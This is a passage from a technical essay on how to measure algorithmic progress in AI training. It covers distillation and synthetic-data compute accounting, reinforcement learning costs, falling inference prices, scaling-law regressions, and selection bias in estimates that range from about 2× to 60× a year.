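Something similar already happens in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that preserved 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If one ignores the 3% loss in capability, that looks like a 33× gain in training efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have existed without its teacher, whose training compute is usually left out of the total.

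Suppose $n$ students share one teacher. If the teacher took $C_T$ to train and each student takes $C_S$, the gain with the teacher's compute included is

$$G = \frac{C_T}{C_S + C_T/n}.$$

For DistilBERT, $C_S$ is $0.03\,C_T$. With one student, the gain is 0.97, slightly below the break-even value of 1. It rises to 7.7 with ten students and 25 with a hundred, and approaches 33 only when the teacher's compute per student is negligible.

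Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that wants to match an existing model can leave it out if someone else has already trained the teacher. An estimate of how much compute the field needs to reach a new level of capability should include it, because the teacher accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI notes that if the largest models so far took $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce their capabilities with less compute but doesn't let them exceed those capabilities with another $10^{25}$ FLOP. So distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier much more than it helps them advance it.

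Synthetic training data raises the same problem, because generating it takes compute. If a teacher model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens at $2N$ operations per token, it uses $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a third as much. Counting only the student's training therefore leaves out more than three quarters of the compute, not including the teacher's own training.

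Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. A critic objected that distillation should give a single jump, because once every company distils its small models, they should improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that if one developer distils an older frontier model into 100 billion parameters, another might distil a newer, better one into 40 billion and get the same benchmark scores. A stronger teacher model allows a smaller student model of the same quality, so the savings can continue for as long as teachers improve. The critic largely accepted this for students of a fixed size. If Byrnes is right, part of the fall in running costs comes from the larger training runs used to make the teachers, so it would be odd to call all of it algorithmic.

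The same critic also wanted to count synthetic data as an algorithmic improvement, since better algorithms produce it. This is reasonable for self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero generated all its training data by playing Go against itself, and few people would describe that as progress in data. The argument is weaker when a model is trained on the outputs of another model a hundred times its size.

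### Reasoning training and longer answers

Reasoning models raise both questions, because developers spend extra compute on training them and users spend extra compute on running them. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in terms of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's earlier GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match the score of a reasoning model such as o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond the result was about 9×. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models it ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

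Ho and Berg put the extra training compute at less than 20%. On a logarithmic scale, 20% would explain only 8% of a tenfold gain, so for these first reasoning models it hardly matters whether the compute total includes reinforcement learning. The estimate of the gain has other weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which base models it used. The GPT models behind the curve also improved through better pretraining methods, which makes compute look more effective than it was and probably biases the estimate downwards. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and there was hardly any on GeoBench or on a test of creative writing.

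Reasoning models use most of their extra compute when they answer. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed to be the same model with reasoning training added. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. They attributed roughly half of the performance gain to the training and half to the longer thinking.

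That split credits training with the longer answers the new model gives even when extended thinking is off. Comparing the two models at the same number of output tokens gives a different picture:

| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal tokens | Points from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

Percentage points are a poor unit, as before, and the comparison relies on one guessed pair of models. Still, most of the improvement on all three tests came from longer answers. Without the training, though, the older model probably couldn't have made good use of so many more tokens.

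How one counts reinforcement learning matters more for later models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have started from GPT-4.1 instead. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Subtracting the effect of compute would therefore credit algorithms with more than all 12 points, although a good part of the gain came from data, reinforcement learning compute and longer answers.

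### Reinforcement learning as a form of compute

By 2026 some developers were publishing the cost of reinforcement learning and the resulting gains in performance. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that the company trained on coding, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks. The larger model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with $2.6 million of reinforcement learning. The smaller one improved from 48.7 to 65.7 with $0.9 million. Scores generally rose with spending, as they do in pretraining, and this is a good reason to count the spending as compute.

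A standard tally could easily miss more than half of the training cost. For the larger model, only 43.5% of the cost went to updating the parameters, while 43.8% went to generating the model's own attempts at the tasks and 12.7% to grading them. The model's token use on the benchmark also generally rose with its scores, so training again raised the cost of running it.

Data also seems to have played a large role. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on the same benchmark. If the test conditions were comparable, about 39 of the 53 points between the two versions came before the reinforcement learning run. The earlier stages included mid-training on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. After that run, Xiaomi distilled abilities from several specialised teachers into the final model, so a full account would have to include the teachers' compute.

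Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar of reinforcement learning buys half as many operations as a dollar of pretraining. A developer who spends 20% of the training budget on reinforcement learning would therefore report it as only 11% of the training FLOP.

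Even with a complete tally, one can't assign reinforcement learning a fixed gain and add it to the effect of pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the two stages together in chess, where every puzzle move can be checked. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, at a rate that rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

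The optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning also changed, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters as the total compute budget grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, also learned better and faster after longer pretraining. These are small models on narrow tasks, but the interaction seems likely to hold more widely. If it does, part of the gain from reasoning training should be credited to the pretraining compute that made it possible.

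Reinforcement learning algorithms also improve. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. On those charts, 100 times more training raised a mathematics score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few data points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also cites an experiment in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's figure is probably best read as a description of OpenAI's early methods.

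### What falling prices measure

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a whole benchmark falls at a constant score. It combines token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost fell by about 5× a year on GPQA Diamond and 12× a year on the AIME mathematics problems.

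Prices can also fall because of competition or cheaper chips. To isolate technical progress, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so profit margins should be thin. Prices for these models fell about 4.6× a year on both tests, or about 3× after correcting for cheaper hardware. They call this remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. This is the third estimate Byrnes compares, and it doesn't directly show how fast training becomes more efficient.

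The number is also rather uncertain. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5× to 6.8×, and the result depends on leaving out models that were poor value for money. Among all open models, the corresponding figure was 0.85×, which means no detectable fall in cost. The developers of the excluded models may have had different goals, such as speed.

Prices per token fall faster than prices per task, because newer models tend to use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than 10× between April 2023 and March 2025. Some newer models use fewer tokens, however. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to match it in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about 3×.

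Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year on the logarithmic odds scale from the previous section, but by only 0.68 with price held constant, so about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending per answer. Similar comparisons showed a much smaller effect for mathematics and software engineering. An analyst who subtracts only training compute would count the gains that came with higher spending as algorithmic improvement.

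Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs the cost of running models to estimate how much work a fixed stock of chips could do if AI carried out AI research. Tadepalli starts from the figure of about 3.2× a year for GPQA Diamond and, because the price data are thin, pools it with three estimates of training efficiency to get about 2.5×. This is understandable, but the cost of running models and the efficiency of training them could easily change at different rates.

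### How each choice moves the algorithmic share

The choice of what counts as algorithmic can greatly change the yearly split. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. With software progress of 3× a year, the algorithmic share is 41% if better data counts as algorithmic. If data accounts for 66% of software progress, as in the small-scale experiment, and is counted separately, the algorithmic share drops to 14%. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× for progress that includes post-training, which would raise the share to between 63% and 72%.

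| Item | Choices that raise the algorithmic share | Choices that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Count it as algorithmic | Give data its own category |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Count only the student's training compute | Add the teacher's training and the cost of writing the data |
| Reinforcement learning | Count only pretraining as compute | Add the model's attempts, the grading and the parameter updates |
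| Longer answers | Compare models' best scores at any cost | Compare scores at equal tokens or equal cost |
| Use of the hardware | Measure compute in dollars or chip-hours | Measure compute in FLOP performed |

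## Estimating algorithmic gains from published models

Published models show what developers achieved with the methods and compute they had at the time. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain also requires knowing how older methods would have performed with more compute, which developers rarely test. Researchers have used three main procedures to work around this missing data, and their estimates range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. All the estimates below except the earliest study's count better training data as part of the gain.

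### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simplest procedure fixes a level of performance and tracks how cheaply developers can reach it.

1. Choose a score on a benchmark or capability index.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note the model's release date and training compute.
3. Add each later model that reached the score with less compute than any model before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the release date.

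If the fitted compute falls from $C_0$ to $C_1$ over $t$ years, the yearly gain is

$$G = \left(\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)^{1/t}.$$

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks, included the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained later architectures, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that level. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet 21 times less and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. A factor of 44 over seven years is 1.7× a year, so the compute requirement halved about every 16 months. The training images stayed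 the same, so the gains did not come from better data.

Small choices changed even this fairly controlled result. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Smoothing the newer networks' learning-rate schedule often raised their measured efficiency by 2× to 4×. The gain also depended on the task. In machine translation, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved about every six months.

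Hernandez and Brown think 44× is probably too low, because it counts only gains made after someone first reached the target. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own large advance on earlier methods. Similarly, they suggest that scaling up an older game-playing network to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used.

The choice of target can matter even more. Epoch AI explains that ordinary growth in compute soon brings old methods up to an easy target, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the target is very hard, an old method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms seem to have contributed nearly everything. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated the effect on ImageNet, this time counting only the network's single best guess. The last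 column converts the paper's halving times into yearly gains.

| Required accuracy | Compute needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time changes more than tenfold between the easiest target and the hardest, and nearly all of that change comes in the last step, from 84% to 88%. This may be because a method with limited data levels off no matter how much compute it uses. That happens in the statistical model Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to vision networks, where accuracy is the product of a compute factor and a data factor, each between 0 and 1. With their fitted values, a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images would level off at about 86%. It would never reach 88%, so the compute saved by later methods at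 that target has no finite value.

Language models show a milder version of the same problem. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match three older models. It halved every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM (a yearly gain of 1.7×), every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1×) and every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3×).

### Catching up with a known level

The highest recent estimate from this procedure is 16× to 60× a year, published by Aaron Scher for MIRI in 2025. Scher scored models from March 2023 to September 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of a dozen performance levels. The slopes had a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of 57×. Epoch AI lists Scher's overall judgement as 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

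This rate measures how quickly a developer can catch up to a level of performance that another has already reached, often with help from distillation, synthetic data or published methods. It doesn't measure how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Catching up could well be faster, since followers also know that the target is achievable.

One critic objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers, Meta and xAI, were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, the initial estimate of the compute required is too high, and the next competent model appears to show a large algorithmic improvement. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less estimated compute,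 but algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

Scher then repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause. The critic's wider complaint, that the method is unreliable, is harder to answer. Estimates for the separate levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and the line that gave 30,000× still gave about 3,000× after Scher removed Grok 3. Most lines had only two to eight models on them. The procedure also keeps only the model that used the least compute at each point, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line and make progress look faster.

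Ho and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2025 "Rosetta Stone" paper. They grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and found yearly gains from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which covers mostly the same range, gave 10×. They also note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the yearly gain would be $5^{12}$, or roughly 240 million times.

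Estimates also depend on which developers' models an analyst includes. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 language models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tracked the smallest amount of compute with which a model reached 15% after correcting for random guessing. Between early 2023 and early 2025, that amount fell 50-fold (about 7× a year) among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold (about 90× a year) when small developers were included.

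*The Closing Window* (2026), a policy study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range of 3× to 60× a year, because falling compute requirements would let dangerous models slip below regulatory thresholds and onto unmonitored hardware. If a capability takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, three years of progress at 3× a year would reduce that to about $4 \times 10^{23}$, which is still a large training run. At 60× a year, it would fall to about $5 \times 10^{19}$, only a few times the largest budget in the small-scale data experiment described above. That seems implausible for a capable general model, so 60× probably reflects a burst of catching up rather than a rate that could last.

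### A scaling law with a time term

A regression can use every model with known inputs, not only those that set efficiency records. It estimates algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that growth in parameters and data doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't trace to more labour or capital and therefore attribute to productivity.

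Erdil and Besiroglu developed the approach for computer vision. They used 124 published models and estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Two years later, Ho and colleagues adapted it to language models, starting from the Chinchilla scaling law and letting both penalty terms shrink with the calendar:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_Y (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_Y (Y-Y_0)}.$$

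$Y$ is the date of publication and $Y_0$ a reference date. The coefficients $\alpha_Y$ and $\beta_Y$ measure how fast better methods reduce the penalties for finite model size and finite data. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they found similar halving times when they included it as a check.

The procedure has four steps:

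1. Collect each model's loss, parameter count, training tokens and publication date.
2. Fit the formula to all the models at once.
3. Convert the time coefficients into equivalent growth in parameters and data.
4. Add the two growth rates, since compute is proportional to $N \times D$.

The third step works because a year of progress multiplies the data penalty by $e^{-\beta_Y}$, and multiplying the dataset by $e^{\beta_Y/\beta}$ would have had the same effect. The same reasoning applies to parameters. With the published coefficients,

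$$\ln G = \frac{\alpha_Y}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_Y}{\beta} = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96,$$

so $G$ is about 2.6× a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data and took the median, which was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. As yearly gains, these are 2.7×, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. The estimate is still in wide use. Tadepalli took it as an input in October 2026, along with the nine-month figure for ImageNet.

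The fit covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the researchers evaluated 25 models themselves. All losses were measured on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The researchers used at most three models from any one paper in the main analysis, because models from the same paper tend to resemble each other.

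The estimate of total progress is more reliable than its split between parameters and data. In the calculation above, nearly all the progress comes from better use of data, but the 95% intervals for $\alpha_Y$ and $\beta_Y$ both include zero, and in the resamples one tends to be high when the other is low. The researchers therefore can't tell whether newer methods make better use of parameters or of data, though the sum of the two effects is nearly always positive.

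The procedure's typical weakness is that researchers have to choose the formula. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions let the exponents change over time, so that the gain from better methods depends on scale. These predicted almost as well, so the data don't rule out scale-dependent improvement, although the main version assumes there is none.

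Other changes also affect the time coefficients. Newer models process longer stretches of text at once, which helps them predict the next token. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that each year's increase in text length lowers the loss by 10% to 60% as much as that year's measured algorithmic progress. Some of the increase in length comes from better algorithms, but part of it may only reflect a change in how researchers test models.

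The fit also gives poor estimates for single inventions. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for transformers, they estimated the architecture's gain at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. Over long periods, the formula implies gains that nobody has observed. Its estimate of pretraining progress compounds to about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving.

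After publication, the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, which made little difference to the numbers. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate of about 3× a year but widened the interval to 1.5×–64×.

### Slopes within model families

Both of those procedures compare models that differ in many ways at once. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained with the same methods and data, however, and within such a family the differences in capability should come mostly from compute. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used this to estimate the effect of compute separately. Their capability scores $C$ come from the combined benchmark scale described earlier, and $F$ is training compute:

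$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

1. Fit a line to each family, and average the slopes to get $k$.
2. Use that $k$ to calculate $b = C - k \ln F$, the algorithmic quality, for every model with known compute.
3. Measure how much $b$ rises per year among the models at the frontier of capability, and call this $\Delta b$.
4. Convert the rise into a yearly compute-equivalent gain, $\exp(\Delta b/k)$.

Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models that weren't distilled, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was

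$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) = \exp(1.77) \approx 6.$$

The result is very sensitive to $k$. Llama and Llama 2 have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which give gains of about 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives about 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 50×. A smaller $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the observed rise in capability is due to compute, so $\Delta b$ increases from 0.297 to about 0.40. Each unit of $b$ is also worth more compute, because $\Delta b$ is divided by $k$.

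Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 has such a shallow slope. They trusted it less than the other two slopes but had no strong reason to drop it. The central estimate of 6× therefore depends on an average over twelve models, all from Meta, and the procedure applies the resulting slope to models from OpenAI, Google and every other developer.

The choice of frontier matters less. Tracking the models with the highest $b$ at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gives an estimate of about 5×.

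### Why the two trends are hard to separate

Estimating $k$ from all models at once would avoid relying on three families, but later models generally have both more compute and better methods. Fitting one line through all of them therefore attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which makes $k$ too large. Ho and colleagues tried this and got a slope of 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7×. When they included release date in the regression along with compute, they got a yearly gain of 20×, which implies a slope of about 0.12. The same data thus produced estimates of the yearly gain that differ more than sevenfold.

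A simplified example shows why. Frontier models in the paper gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Suppose that their compute grew by exactly 4.5× every year, which adds $\ln 4.5 = 1.50$ to $\ln F$. The two contributions then have to satisfy

$$1.50\,k + \Delta b = 0.55.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Every row of the following table fits the frontier trend perfectly.

| Slope $k$ | Rise in $b$ per year | Algorithmic gain per year |
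|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.37 | 22× |
| 0.168 (average of families) | 0.30 | 5.9× |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.22 (all models pooled) | 0.22 | 2.7× |

The gains in the last column are close to those Ho and colleagues obtained from real models with the same slopes, so this trade-off probably explains most of the spread in their results. Statisticians call the problem collinearity. More frontier models wouldn't solve it as long as compute kept growing at a steady rate, because each would add another point to the same trend.

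Comparing models that were released at about the same time but used different amounts of compute helps separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. But these models usually come from different laboratories or serve different purposes, and their developers chose how much compute to use, so compute may not be the only reason their performance differs.

### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

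Mertens and colleagues found large differences between laboratories in a set of 809 models, whereas the 2024 regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Their own regression predicts the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score from its compute, release period and developer. It estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even after these adjustments, models from the major developers differed widely in efficiency. A model at the 10th percentile would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

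Some of this comes from how compute is counted. The compute figures are just $6ND$, so they leave out the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data, which may partly explain Microsoft's lead. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is roughly 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

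If differences between laboratories were unrelated to compute, they would only add noise, which a larger sample would reduce. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines the case where they are related. It simplifies the 2024 regression by assuming that models are so large that only the data penalty matters and that there is no irreducible loss.

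Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date, so that its data is worth $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as much as usual. The true relation is then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_Y\,(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon.$$

The true rate of algorithmic progress is $r = \beta_Y/\beta$. An analyst can't observe $\varepsilon$, so they fit the equation without the last term. If labs with better methods also tend to use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data.

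To see how much, let $s$ be the yearly growth in $\ln D$, and let $V$ be the variance in $\ln D$ that remains after removing this trend. Define

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln D, \varepsilon)}{V}.$$

By definition $\varepsilon$ has no trend over time, so the best linear prediction of it from data and date is $\lambda \ln D - \lambda s Y$, plus a constant. Putting this in place of $\varepsilon$ gives the coefficients that the regression will find in a large sample:

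$$\hat\beta = \beta\,(1+\lambda), \qquad \hat\beta_Y = \beta_Y - \beta\lambda s.$$

The estimated rate of progress is the ratio of the two:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \lambda s}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \hat r - r = -\frac{\lambda\,(r+s)}{1+\lambda}.$$

As long as datasets and methods are both improving and $\lambda$ is above $-1$, the error has the opposite sign to $\lambda$.

- If better laboratories use more data, $\lambda$ is positive and the regression understates algorithmic progress. This would happen if the companies with the strongest data engineering also had the strongest algorithms.
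- If better laboratories use less data, $\lambda$ is negative and the regression overstates progress. A company with superior methods may be able to release the leading model without a huge training run, while a rival with weaker methods has to make up the difference with scale.

Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, commonly seen as inefficient models with enormous budgets, would be examples of the negative case. But the largest companies can afford both the best researchers and the most chips. Whitfill thinks the overall sign is hard to know, and it may well have changed over the years.

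A simulation in the note gives a sense of the size of the effect. Whitfill used the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with $\beta = 0.37$ and a true rate of progress of 45% a year, measured in logarithms. Whitfill then added made-up differences between laboratories and varied their correlation with the amount of data, running 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

| Correlation between methods and data | True rate | Average estimated rate |
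|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 93% |

Under the formula, these results correspond to a $\lambda$ of about 0.25 in either direction, so a moderate relation between quality and scale is enough to cut the estimate to about a third or double it. The exact figures depend on how much the laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also offers a rough check on the real estimate. The data exponent $\beta$ is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. Since the rate of progress is $\beta_Y/\beta$, using the larger exponent would divide it by about nine. The earlier calculation's rate for data would fall from 0.90 to 0.10 a year, or about 1.1× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

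They probably do. If selection were the whole explanation, $1+\lambda$ would have to be $0.04/0.37$, or 0.11. But selection biases the time coefficient as well as the exponent, and the first-pass check corrects only the exponent. Correcting both gives

$$r = (1+\lambda)\,\hat r + \lambda s \approx 0.10 - 0.89\,s,$$

which is negative as soon as datasets grow by more than about 12% a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have grown about 2.5× a year. Selection strong enough to explain the gap in the exponents would therefore mean that methods had been getting worse, which nobody believes. Ho and colleagues have a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike. The ninefold correction is thus too pessimistic as a best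 estimate, although a bias of two or three times in either direction remains quite possible.

The problem affects nearly every estimate based on published models. Adding a separate term for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues did, removes lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't help when a company gives its most promising method the largest training run. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute a laboratory used without changing its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, unless the engineers used the delay to improve their algorithms. The other remedy is to run experiments in which the researchers decide how much compute each method gets.

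### A best guess of 10× a year

Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining, and counts gains from better data. Ho added that these numbers might change depending on the day.

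Estimates from different methods support an algorithmic gain of at least several times a year. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 suggests 2× to 5× a year. Another regression from 2025, co-authored by Whitfill, found 3×, with an interval from 2× to 40×. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these studies use overlapping sets of models and have the same difficulty separating the effects of compute from those of time.

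The interval is so wide partly because there is too little data. An estimate requires each model's release date, capability score and training compute. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Across the studies in Ho's review, the individual ranges extend from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Relaxing a single statistical assumption can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

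Post-training is one reason to go above the older figure of 3×, which covers only pretraining, but it adds uncertainty because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. The only yearly rate for post-training in Ho's review is an informal 3× that Anthropic gave without explanation. Ho would lower the overall estimate slightly to account for training aimed at benchmarks, but not by much, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

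Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could produce such a rate. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would make methods about a million times as efficient, which is hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. The ends of the interval would compound to 64× and about 16 billion× over six years. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and a few improvements that help more as compute grows.

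## Measuring algorithmic gains by training models at several scales

Experiments avoid the selection problem that affects published models, because researchers can give an old and a new method the same data and budget. But researchers can usually afford to train only small models, so they also need to know whether a gain stays the same as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues used such experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000× gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. At small scale, they could explain a gain of less than 100×. They attribute most of the rest to two inventions whose advantage grew as developers used more compute. The revised version of their paper gives a total gain of 3,360×, but articles based on the first version give larger numbers. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives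 a total of 21,400×, and a gain from the transformer of 91× instead of 77× at 2017 compute levels.

### Removing one refinement at a time

An ablation takes a working system, removes or reverts one component, and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a very small transformer, retuning the learning rate for each variant. They recorded the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

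No single refinement gave a twofold gain. The largest gains came from changing the position of the normalisation step, the optimiser and the position encodings. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each block of the network) gave a factor of 1.17, and a simpler normalisation formula gave 1.09.

The gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encodings and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The same calculation would make it 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9.

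They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Measuring the value of modern engines by this swap would therefore overestimate it. The optimiser Adam is a real example of such a mismatch, since it helps transformers but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

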